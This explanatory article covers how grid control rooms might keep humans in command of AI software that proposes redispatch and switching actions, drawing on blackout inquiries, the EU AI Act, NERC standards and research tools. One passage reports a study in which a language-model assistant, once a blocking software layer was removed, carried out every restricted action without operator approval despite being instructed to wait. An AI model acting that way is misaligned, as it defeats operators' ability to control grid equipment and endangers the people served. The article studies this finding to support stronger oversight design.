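# Human command and two-operator confirmation in AI-assisted power grid control rooms

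## Grid control rooms and how failures spread

Human command and two-operator confirmation are safeguards on the instructions that control rooms send to an electricity grid. Under human command, people decide whether, when and how a computer system may influence the grid, and they can override it. Under two-operator confirmation, two authorised people must each confirm an individual command before it is sent. Grid companies have a new reason to consider both safeguards, because AI software now proposes steps that their staff used to work out alone. How much checking is possible depends first on physics, since some faults leave an hour for a decision and others less than a second.

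### Who sits in the control room

Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances, in North America mostly at 230 to 765 kilovolts (kV), and distribution lines deliver it at lower voltages to homes and businesses. Staff in transmission control rooms balance generation against demand and monitor power flows across a whole region. Staff in distribution control rooms isolate faults, reroute supply and direct repair crews on the local network day to day. In both, the operators are the certified people who may issue dispatch and switching commands.

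Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) report in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* that control rooms usually have three to five operators per shift, with shifts of about twelve hours that rotate between days and nights. The operators monitor the grid, answer alarms, assess reliability, talk to other control centres and write switching orders, often all at once. On a three-person shift, a rule that requires two operators for a command leaves only one to do the other work.

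Operators monitor and control the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Small computers in substations and power plants read voltages, flows and the positions of circuit breakers, and a master station collects the readings at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. Operators can also open a breaker many kilometres away by selecting it on a screen. A state estimator fits the readings to a mathematical model of the grid, and contingency analysis then removes lines and generators from that model to find the overloads that would follow. Nobody can watch thousands of values at once, so operators depend on alarms that trigger when a breaker changes position or a flow crosses its limit.

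Operators' commands differ a good deal in how fast they work and how much harm they do. Redispatch, the main tool for controlling flows, changes the output of chosen generators so that less power crosses a strained line. Switching takes lines, transformers or voltage-control equipment in and out of service. Load shedding disconnects customers when other means fail. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, a joint government inquiry, gives the best account of how these tools work under pressure in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At the time of the blackout, cuts to scheduled power trades between regions usually took 30 to 60 minutes to take effect. Operators could shed load quickly wherever it was on a SCADA-controlled breaker, but the grid company at the centre of the blackout had few of these breakers, and where there were none, staff had to go out and switch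 by hand.

### Flows, heat and the N-1 rule

Electricity divides among all the paths open to it in inverse proportion to their impedance (their opposition to alternating current), so operators cannot direct it down a single chosen line. When a line trips, its breakers open and take it out of service, and the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining paths.

Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts (MW) into a city, 300 MW each, and each line has an emergency limit of 400 MW. If one trips, the other two carry 450 MW each, so both are overloaded even though every line was within its limit before the trip. Under the N-1 security rule, the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single element. In this example, the rule caps the total at 800 MW, although the three lines together could carry 1,200 MW.

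Heat usually sets the limit. Current warms the conductor, which expands and sags. If the line sags too close to a tree, current arcs across and causes a short circuit. The thermal limit is the highest flow that keeps the conductor cool enough to prevent this and to avoid damaging the metal. Grid companies commonly set a normal rating, based on a conductor temperature of perhaps 90°C, and a higher emergency rating, based on perhaps 100°C and valid only for a set period. The emergency rating can be higher because a conductor takes time to heat up. In Ohio in 2003, a 138-kV line carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree.

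Such margins depend on the weather. FirstEnergy, the grid company that owned the line, assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated many of its summer emergency ratings. That afternoon the wind in parts of the area was between zero and 0.6.

N-1 security also includes a deadline. After the grid loses an element, it is less able to withstand another loss, so operators have to work out the new worst case and prepare for it. The North American policy in force in 2003 required them to do this as soon as practical and within 30 minutes at most.

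### Relays act without operators

Protection relays operate without human involvement. They measure current and voltage locally and signal circuit breakers to open when the readings match a fault. A relay can trip a line in less than a tenth of a second.

The commonest type on transmission lines, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so the impedance Z (voltage divided by current) drops. The relay compares Z with several zones. Zone 1 covers about 80 per cent of the line, and the relay trips the line with no added delay for a fault there. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and has a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup for other relays, and has a delay of one or two seconds. A severe overload can lower Z as much as a distant fault does, so the relay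 may trip a line that has no fault. If the voltage falls to 90 per cent of normal while the current doubles, for example, Z falls to 45 per cent of its former value.

A relay of this kind protects one piece of equipment, regardless of the effect on neighbouring equipment. Of the protection systems described in *Methodologies for a dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of the fast cascade* (Henneaux, Kirschen and Labeau, 2014), only those that automatically shed load or pumped-storage units serve the grid as a whole. The others can save a line or a generator while making conditions on the wider grid worse.

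### Slow cascade, fast cascade, recovery

A cascading failure is a sequence of outages in which each loss overloads or destabilises other equipment. Henneaux and colleagues divide a typical cascade into phases by speed. In the slow cascade, outages are minutes to hours apart. The N-1 rule has kept the grid electrically stable after the first loss, and operators try to correct the problem before the next failure, which often comes from heating. If they don't act in time, a further outage makes the grid unstable and starts the fast cascade, in which events are milliseconds to tens of seconds apart. Relays disconnect equipment, automatic load shedding counteracts the cascade, and people can do nothing until the grid settles, either in blackout or with some customers cut off. The recovery that follows is slow.

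An operator's own command can move a grid from one phase of a failure to the next. At 22:10:11 on 4 November 2006, staff joined two busbars (the conductors that link lines within a substation) at Landesbergen in Germany. The first of 14 lines tripped two seconds later, and by 22:10:30 the European grid had split into three. In the western part, automatic systems disconnected about 17,000 MW of load, which prevented a blackout there.

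Real events do not always fit the scheme so well. In the September 2011 outage in the southwestern United States, 11 minutes passed between the loss of the first line and the last. That was long enough for some response, but *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, by Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, notes that the regional coordinator issued no directives. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade of excessive voltage and had little to do with hot conductors. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, records that voltages had fluctuated since 10:30. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the last alternating-current links to France and Morocco opened at 12:33:21.

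Spanish operators had shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage when connected. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. The rest had to be switched on manually, and 24 seconds was too short for that. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

### 14 August 2003

The North American blackout of 2003 had an unusually long slow phase, and operators made little use of it. The blackout began in northern Ohio, in FirstEnergy's area, on a warm, calm afternoon. At 13:31 a 597-MW generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, and the company had to import more power over its lines. At 14:14 its alarm software stalled. SCADA still delivered correct measurements and operators could still send commands, but no alarms sounded or printed, and the company had no device to warn operators that the alarms had failed.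 They did not suspect the failure for more than 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the inquiry by NERC, the North American body that set reliability standards. On an ordinary day, scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time.

The computer staff knew more, because automatic pages had alerted them at 14:41 and 14:54 that two servers had failed. They restarted one at 15:08, believed the trouble was over, and did not check with the control room.

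The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across many companies' areas, 37 in this case. MISO and FirstEnergy should have checked each other, but both lost sight of the grid's condition that afternoon for unrelated reasons. At MISO, an analyst had switched off the automatic trigger of the state estimator to repair a fault, forgotten to switch it on again and gone to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the program still failed because its model included a line that had tripped at 14:02. MISO got no usable contingency analysis until 15:41.

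Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost its main 345-kV lines one after another:

| Line | Time of loss | Flow at the time | Immediate cause | Time to the next 345-kV loss in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% of emergency rating | Tree | 26 minutes |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% of emergency rating | Tree | 9½ minutes |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% of emergency rating | Tree | 24 minutes |
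| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | Above 120% of rating | Relay, no fault | 3 minutes |

The first three lines failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath them. None was loaded above its emergency rating. Once the first line was lost, the area was no longer N-1 secure, and the operators had 30 minutes to restore that security but did not know it.

FirstEnergy's operators had several hints that something was wrong. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring grid company, called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip on Star–South Canton, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, the last time to warn, "We ain't going to be here much longer." The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the people in the control room rarely passed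 such clues to one another. As a result, having several trained people in the building did not provide several checks. One of them sat across the hall from the rest, and they kept separate handwritten logs. One desk's log records the loss of alarms at 14:14 and the other's at 15:45, though the writers may have added the entries later.

People outside FirstEnergy tried to act but stopped to verify first. At 15:35, AEP asked PJM, its own reliability coordinator, to arrange 350 MW of relief for the Star–South Canton line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators tried to confirm why this one was so large, and the line tripped while they were still discussing it. The delay probably did no harm, because the Task Force calculated that the relief would barely have reduced the overload. Only heavy load shedding around Cleveland would have worked.

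The amount of load that operators needed to shed grew during the afternoon. Investigators modelled cuts of 500 and then 1,000 MW before 15:41 and concluded that shedding load then would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service later. Just before 16:05:57, the necessary cut was 1,500 MW. FirstEnergy's operators began to understand the situation at about 15:45, which left them about 20 minutes to act while 138-kV lines were failing around Akron. They did not shed any load or declare an emergency.

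Then a zone 3 relay opened the Sammis–Star line because high current and low voltage had pushed the apparent impedance into the relay's range, even though there was no short circuit. The grid steadied for three minutes, until two more 345-kV lines tripped at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06 and large power swings began. Most of the collapse happened between 16:10:36 and 16:13. More than 508 generating units shut down, and the blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, some of whom waited four days for power.

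Henneaux and colleagues attribute the blackout to a voltage collapse, a runaway fall in voltage. The Task Force had rejected that explanation on good evidence, because voltages in Ohio were low but settled after each loss until the next line failed. This detail is important for operators because each stable period was a chance to act. The investigators also thought that slower relays might have stretched the later stage to between 15 minutes and an hour, so the point where the slow cascade ends is partly an engineering choice.

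### Time for one person, time for two

At FirstEnergy, no one had proposed a redispatch or a load cut for a colleague to approve, so a confirmation rule would have changed nothing until somebody understood the situation. Once somebody does, the delay matters. A second confirmation that takes two minutes uses a fifteenth of the 30-minute N-1 window and a fifth of the interval between the second and third line losses in Ohio. The collapse in Spain took only about a fifth of those two minutes. Which decisions leave enough time for one person to judge, and which leave enough for two?

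## What it means for humans to be in command

To be in command, an operator needs both time to judge a proposed command and the right to refuse it. An operator with an hour to study a proposal still lacks control if company procedure obliges her to accept it, as does one who may refuse but has only four seconds to do so. Human-in-command is the European term for an arrangement that meets both requirements. It is easy to confuse with human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, which require less.

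### Three terms for human control

The term comes from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body in which employers, workers and other groups advise on EU policy. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion on how AI would affect work and society, the committee called for people to keep control of machines at all times. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, said in the EESC's announcement that people should command "if, when and how AI is used" as well as keep technical control.

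Two years later the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined all three terms in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the experts thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it at work. Human-in-command is broader, because people oversee everything the system does, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it in a given situation.

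In a control room, a proposed action waits for approval if the operator is in the loop, but goes ahead unless the operator intervenes if she is on the loop. Human-in-command concerns who chooses between those defaults and who can change the choice. A grid company in command of its software might require approval for all switching but let small redispatch steps run under supervision. An operator can be in the loop without being in command, for example if she must click "approve" on every step but cannot turn the software off.

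### One overload, three arrangements

Suppose a line trips at 14:00 and its power shifts to a parallel line, which can carry the extra flow for 30 minutes before it sags too far. At 14:02, AI software finds that moving 80 MW of generation from a plant in the west to one in the east would fix the problem. The change takes 20 minutes to have its full effect.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call the latest useful moment to start an action the Last Time To Decide, and compute it by subtracting the action's lead time from the deadline:

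Last Time To Decide = 14:30 − 20 minutes = 14:10

A switching action that takes five minutes could wait until 14:25.

With a human in the loop, the proposal appears at 14:02 and no generator changes its output until the operator approves. She is on the phone with a neighbouring control room until 14:12. By then the redispatch would come too late, so she has 13 minutes to find and check a switching action. If she can't, she has to shed load.

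With a human on the loop, the software starts the redispatch at 14:02 and the operator can stop it. The telephone call now does no harm. But suppose a repair crew took a transformer out of service that morning and nobody updated the software's model of the grid. The extra power from the east then overloads another line, and the operator finds out only after the flows have begun to change.

With humans in command, the grid company set the rules weeks earlier. The software may move up to 50 MW on this corridor by itself, but anything larger needs approval. Any operator on shift may turn the software off. The 80 MW proposal goes to the operator, who knows about the transformer. She rejects it, picks another generator and switches the software off for that corridor until someone corrects the model. The telephone call is still a problem, so the company has to plan for it, for instance by naming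 a colleague to decide when she is busy.

At a given moment, the operator's screen could look the same whether a human is in the loop or humans are in command, so an inspector who looked only at the approval button could not tell which arrangement was in place.

### Requirements that an inspector could test

"Command" is too vague to audit, but it can be divided into seven requirements, each of which a grid company could test.

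| Requirement | A test |
|---|---|
| Authority to refuse, override and switch off | An operator rejects a proposal and turns the software off on an ordinary shift without asking a manager |
| Information and time to judge | An operator checks a proposal against measurements and a simulation before the Last Time To Decide |
| Competence | In training, operators catch proposals that contain planted errors |
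| Working manual fallback | A shift runs the grid for several hours with the AI software off |
| No path from model to equipment that avoids the operator | Engineers trace every route and try to send a command without authorisation |
| A named person accountable | The roster gives one name for any minute of the past month |
| A complete record | An investigator can reconstruct each proposal, what the operator saw, and who decided what, refusals included |

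Operators can have authority on paper that they don't feel free to use. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended in 2004 that operators who shed load under approved guidelines be protected from liability and retaliation. An operator who expects to be punished for cutting off a city will hesitate even if her job description allows it. AI adds a milder version of the same problem. If operators have to explain a refusal in writing but can approve with one click, tired operators will approve.

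How much time an operator needs depends on how much of the work the software saves. Grid operators today explore remedies by hand and verify them with simulations, and Mussi and colleagues report that they have little access to automated assistants. A good proposal shortens the search, but the operator still has to verify it. In the example above, she has eight minutes to do so, from 14:02 to 14:10. If her simulation takes ten minutes, she isn't judging the proposal in any useful sense.

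Falling back to manual control depends on operators noticing that they need to. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice when their alarms failed in 2003. Control rooms therefore need a separate signal that the AI software has stopped or is working from old data, and operators need regular practice working without the software.

The rule against bypasses covers more than breaker commands. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid that needs operator approval to use any tool that changes the state of the system, triggers notifications or starts an outside process. This scope is sensible because software that rewrites an alarm threshold, or a forecast that another automatic controller relies on, affects equipment without sending it a command. Instructing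 the model to wait for approval is not enough. When the researchers removed the software layer that blocked restricted actions, the same model carried out every one of them without approval.

Grid companies already tend to name the person responsible. According to Mussi and colleagues, when several control centres or field teams work on the same congestion, operating rules designate a lead operator in advance, by geography or by escalation to management. Record-keeping is weaker, as FirstEnergy's conflicting logs from 2003 illustrate. Mylonas and colleagues want the software to log each tool call with its inputs, time and result, together with the operator's decision. Such a log would show the sequence of events, but not what the operator understood when she gave her approval.

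### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe stop. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically.

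This comes close to the list above, with some gaps. Article 14 does not require approval of each action, so supervision with a stop button may satisfy it. It also does not require a grid company to show that it can run the grid by hand. And a "safe state" is hard to define for a grid, because software that stops after four of ten switching steps may leave the network weaker than if it had never started or had finished all ten.

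Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm certain AI identifications before anyone acts on them. It applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, and EU or national law may waive it for police and border authorities. A grid company may adopt a similar rule for its control room, but Article 14(5) doesn't legally require it to.

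It is unclear whether the rest of Article 14 covers a control-room assistant. The Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity among its high-risk uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out three conditions that must all hold: the software is a safety component, it serves the management and operation of the supply, and the company using it has been designated a critical entity by its government. The same software falls outside this category when a company without that designation uses it.

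The hard part is "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) restrict it to software that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and exclude tools that merely inform or optimise. The examples for electricity are difficult to reconcile:

| Software | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
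| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | No |
| Predicts outages and warns the control room, where operators may switch loads | No |
| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |

None of the examples is a tool that recommends a particular switching or redispatch step. Such a tool could count as high-risk because it exists partly to stop lines overheating, which is physical protection. However, the Commission tells assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent the damage, and relays will usually trip a line before it is ruined. The Commission also leaves the outage-warning tool out of the high-risk class partly because it only adds to the operators' options. Yet Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), describing the draft's approach to employment, notes that a system can still be high-risk when a human formally takes the final decision.

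The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision. A switching assistant could hardly qualify, because in the Commission's view software that makes a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

In July, two months after the Commission published its draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The recitals exclude software used solely for user assistance or performance optimisation. A vendor could describe a redispatch assistant that way, but a wrong recommendation that blacks out a region endangers people, so a grid company would be unwise to plan on being exempt. It can avoid the argument by writing the high-risk requirements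 into its purchase contracts, which the Commission expects some companies to do anyway.

The Omnibus also delayed the start of the high-risk duties for electricity from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, is finished and the rest are still in development.

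Software already on the market before the December 2027 date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same model. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A privately owned grid company that buys early could therefore run an assistant for years without Article 14 applying, although the exemption may not last because AI products change so often.

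Companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the AI system's risk class, but since the Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level. This is a much looser requirement than the certification operators need to run the grid.

### North American rules and official guidance

NERC's reliability standards for the North American grid require transmission companies to fill their real-time operating positions with certified people. The standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout and have been mandatory in the United States since 2007. One standard, TOP-001, requires each company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing "operating instructions". NERC defines these as commands by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the grid, and it expressly excludes discussion of possible options. By that definition,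 an AI proposal on a screen is an option until an operator gives it as an instruction.

A company must comply with an operating instruction from its transmission operator unless the action is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Software does not issue operating instructions, so an operator can reject its proposal without any of these grounds.

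TOP-001 also gives operators authority over their own tools by requiring that they be able to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. Control rooms could reasonably treat an update to AI software as the same kind of outage, given how repairs to monitoring software went wrong at MISO and FirstEnergy in 2003. Another standard, EOP-008, requires a plan for losing the control centre altogether, with backup functions in place within two hours. That plan covers lost buildings and systems, but it does not test whether operators can still find a remedy unaided after years of working with an assistant.

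None of this bans automatic control, and neither does official advice on AI. In December 2025, the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, including SCADA. The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety and advise against leaving safety decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network, and they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. The advice is voluntary and supports most of the seven requirements, but it does not call for a second operator.

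### Approving every action, or setting limits in advance

Relay operations and fast cascades leave no time for human approval, so people cannot approve everything, even though that would be the simplest way to keep them in command. Workload also limits how much they can approve, even when the grid is calm. If a proper check takes three minutes and the software produces 20 proposals an hour, checking occupies one operator full time, on a shift that may have three operators.

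Approval can also become nominal. An operator who has approved 400 sound proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one, and if she approves it without studying it, the record shows her name but she has made no judgement. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real job. This is opinion rather than evidence, but the concern is valid. Requiring more approvals can reduce people's control if each one gets less attention.

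People can instead exercise command through limits they set beforehand. Grids have worked this way for decades. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady, without an operator approving each step. Operators choose which plants take part and can suspend the scheme. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar option for railways, in which software reschedules trains by itself while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds.

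For a redispatch assistant, the limits might specify which generators it may use, the largest single step it may take, how old its measurements may be and the weather in which it must stop. They should also cap the total change, because ten steps of 50 MW in an hour amount to 500 MW, which the company would never have let the software change in one go. Once it reaches a limit, the software should hold its last safe setting and hand the decision to an operator while she still has time to make it. In the example, a handover at 14:09 would leave her one minute.

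People can still make mistakes when they set limits in advance. They work in calmer conditions and more people can check the limits, but nobody knows what the day will be like. FirstEnergy's summer line ratings, for example, assumed more wind than there was on the day of the 2003 blackout. So the operators on shift need the power to tighten a limit immediately, while loosening one should take longer and involve more people.

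North American rules for remedial action schemes are one example of that care. These schemes automatically trip generators or shed load after a particular outage, without an operator's approval. Under NERC's standard PRC-012, the reliability coordinator must review a scheme before it goes into service, and planners must evaluate it again at least every five years. Five years is probably too long for AI software, which can behave differently after a single update.

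## How AI proposes actions to operators

An operator can judge a proposal better if she knows how the software arrived at it and what it left out. Most available tools search through possible grid layouts, and a newer group uses a language model as an interface to conventional engineering software. Few have reached control rooms, where operators still do most of this work by hand.

### An overload solved by hand

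For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight operators in a regional control room of TenneT, the Dutch grid company, and followed one overload from start to finish. The load on a circuit rose to 110 per cent of its limit. The operator decided not to intervene yet but to prepare a backup plan. He then checked the forecast, which showed no such overload. At 120 per cent he looked for a way to reroute the power. He tested two switching options in a contingency study, but neither was good enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. He isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the circuit but left the grid without N-1 security, and then arranged 50 MW of redispatch from two producers as a lasting solution. While he waited for the redispatch to take effect, he found that the overload was caused by a plant that had declared an output of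 zero but was producing 70 MW.

Software could have tested thousands of switching options in the time the operator took to test two. But software using the same forecast would not have detected the overload. Koster reports that forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and operators complained that these were soon out of date.

### From measurements to the screen

A real-time recommendation starts with the state estimator's model of the grid, which the software searches for overloads. For each line it calculates:

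N-1 loading = highest flow after any single outage / the line's limit

In the earlier example of a city with three lines, the present loading is 300 / 400, or 75 per cent, but the N-1 loading is 450 / 400, or 112.5 per cent. The software therefore flags a problem before any line has failed.

Next, the AI generates candidate actions. Many tools focus on topology, the pattern in which lines connect. They propose opening or closing busbar couplers, the switches that join busbars within a substation. Once a coupler is open, power can't pass directly between the lines on either side of it, and flows shift across the surrounding grid. Switching a coupler costs almost nothing, whereas grid companies have to pay for redispatch. But it can do harm. The European grid split in 2006 began when staff joined two busbars at Landesbergen.

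The difficulty is the number of combinations. Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, put the theoretical maximum for a test grid of 118 substations at 2⁵³² layouts. Software can simulate only a tiny fraction of these, so it usually begins with a shortcut, the DC approximation:

flow on a line = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends of the line, and x is its reactance, the main part of its impedance. The formula is fast to compute because it ignores losses and assumes normal voltage everywhere. It therefore can't detect voltage problems, such as the excessive voltages behind the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. For this reason, good tools run a full alternating-current (AC) simulation on the best candidates before ranking and displaying them.

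### Agents that learn from a simulator

In reinforcement learning, software called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a reward when they work, and learns which ones to try first. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an operator's assistant built around such an agent at the Vienna company enliteAI. When a line was about to exceed its limit, the agent searched for remedies and presented a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator could test each remedy in a simulation and then confirm one.

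The agent, combined with a redispatch optimiser, had won a 2022 competition on simulated grids run by the French grid company RTE. The combination achieved a survival rate of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60 per cent.

Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happened when the forecast was wrong. They let the agent plan a day's switching and then changed the wind output, for example by raising it 25 per cent in the east and lowering it 25 per cent in the west. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share made it much worse than doing nothing would have, with potentially disastrous overloads. Three seconds is fast, but when the forecast may be wrong, the operator needs the time saved to check whether the proposed action would reduce congestion or worsen it.

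The developers wrote in 2023 that use in a real control room was still a long way off. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) still described grid companies' use of topology control as minimal. It singled out only GridOptions as a real-world pioneer, and that tool works by explicit calculation.

### GridOptions and the planners' tools

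TenneT's GridOptions helps operators plan for the next day and does not respond to live faults. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kV grid. Operators check whether the next day's grid will be secure in the evening, when they can wait about an hour for suggestions.

The method resembles route planning. The tool calculates flows for every permitted layout at every hour, using the DC approximation, and keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches. It assigns each move from one hour to the next a penalty based on how heavily the lines are loaded and how much switching the move requires. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty. The tool repeats this with many different weights on loading and switching, groups similar routes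 and keeps 20 to 30. These go through a full AC simulation before operators see them. None of this requires a trained model, so an engineer can trace any suggestion back to the flows and weights that produced it.

Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, report that simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. This figure compares the tool with no switching at all, which can overstate the benefit of software. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* estimates that switching could in theory reduce the cost measure it used by about half, but German planners were already achieving some 70 per cent of that gain by hand.

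In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of strategies, which the software tested against each new forecast. Calculating a fresh set every day took too long, and operators need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they use it. The developers would revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. This lets operators do much of their judging in advance, in calm conditions, so that in the evening they only have to decide whether a familiar plan suits the next day.

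A list can also mislead by leaving out options. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) studied a badly congested Dutch day when the N-1 loading reached 144 per cent with all couplers closed. They scored plans on four measures: the worst N-1 loading, the number of open couplers, the number of times operators would have to switch, and the hours spent away from the standard layout. An exact method found every plan for which no other plan was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. There were about 164 million such plans, but only 83 different sets of scores. The best plans for loading reduced the worst N-1 loading to about 80 per cent.

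An evolutionary algorithm, which improves candidate plans by random changes and selection, found no plan below 100 per cent on the same data. An operator who saw only its suggestions would have concluded that she had to pay for redispatch. The exact method took less than three minutes, after long preparatory calculations. The test covered a single day, used the DC approximation and assumed a correct forecast, so it doesn't show how often evolutionary searches miss good plans.

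The newest trial also uses an evolutionary search, but of a different design. Elia Group, which owns grid companies in Belgium and Germany, developed an optimiser that evaluates tens of thousands of layouts per second on graphics processors. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) report in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* that it delivers AC-checked options in under 15 minutes, and that planners at two European grid companies were evaluating it in May 2026. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes for this step and those in Belgium aim for less than 30, so a slower tool would leave them no time to review the options. They need that time because the optimiser does not check short-circuit currents or whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance.

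### Language models that call solvers

A language model can translate an operator's question into instructions for software that calculates power flows, which the model can't do reliably itself. Jin and Kim (2025) built such a system, *GridMind*, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Its agents take requests in ordinary language and call one solver for optimal power flow (the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits) and another for N-1 analysis. The system gave correct solutions with every language model they tried, but they used standard test grids, and operators need more than correct solutions to clearly posed problems. The similarly named *Grid-Mind* (2026) is a separate system that assesses requests to connect new plants.

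eGridGPT, from the US laboratory NREL (now NLR), is the assistant closest in purpose to a control room. NREL's *eGridGPT* (2024) presented it as a concept for a virtual assistant to operators. Global Transmission's *NERC's eGridGPT model*, a trade-press account, describes a training process that includes a benchmark against NERC's operator exams, and a digital twin that tests the recommendations. The exams test knowledge of the rules, while the simulation tests whether a particular step would work. However, if the same transformer outage is missing from both the model's information and the twin, the simulation will confirm the mistaken recommendation. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from December 2025, places the greatest need for assistance in abnormal operation, when operators also have the least time to read.

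In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) had a language model write switching plans for a grid where lines had been deliberately shut down to prevent wildfires. Operators could then open up to three more lines to reduce load shedding. The model had to write its plan in a fixed format, so that ordinary software could reject any plan that named an unavailable line or opened too many. Without special training, its plans failed the AC power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. Training on solved examples cut failures to single digits. The base model was small and dated from April 2025, so its failure rate before training is weak evidence of how current models would perform. A simple neural network failed even less often than the trained language model, which weakens the case for this approach, but the network sometimes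 chose expensive plans.

The table shows the status of these tools in the most recent accounts, which run to June 2026.

| Tool | Output | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| enliteAI's assistant | Ranked remedies in under three seconds | Simulated grid | Demonstration, 2023 |
| GridOptions | Several plans for the coming day | Dutch operational data and a user study | In use at TenneT |
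| Elia Group's optimiser | Varied switching plans in under 15 minutes | Planners' evaluation under way | On trial |
| eGridGPT | Advice tested in a digital twin | Operator exams and simulation | Research prototype |
| GridMind | Solver results in ordinary language | Standard test grids | Simulated only |
| Chehade and Zhu's model | Plans to open up to three lines | Simulated grid | Simulated only |

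The 2026 review *Power Grid Topology Control* calls GridOptions the first decision-support tool for topology switching in real control rooms. In 2025, Koster found that it was still at an early stage of development.

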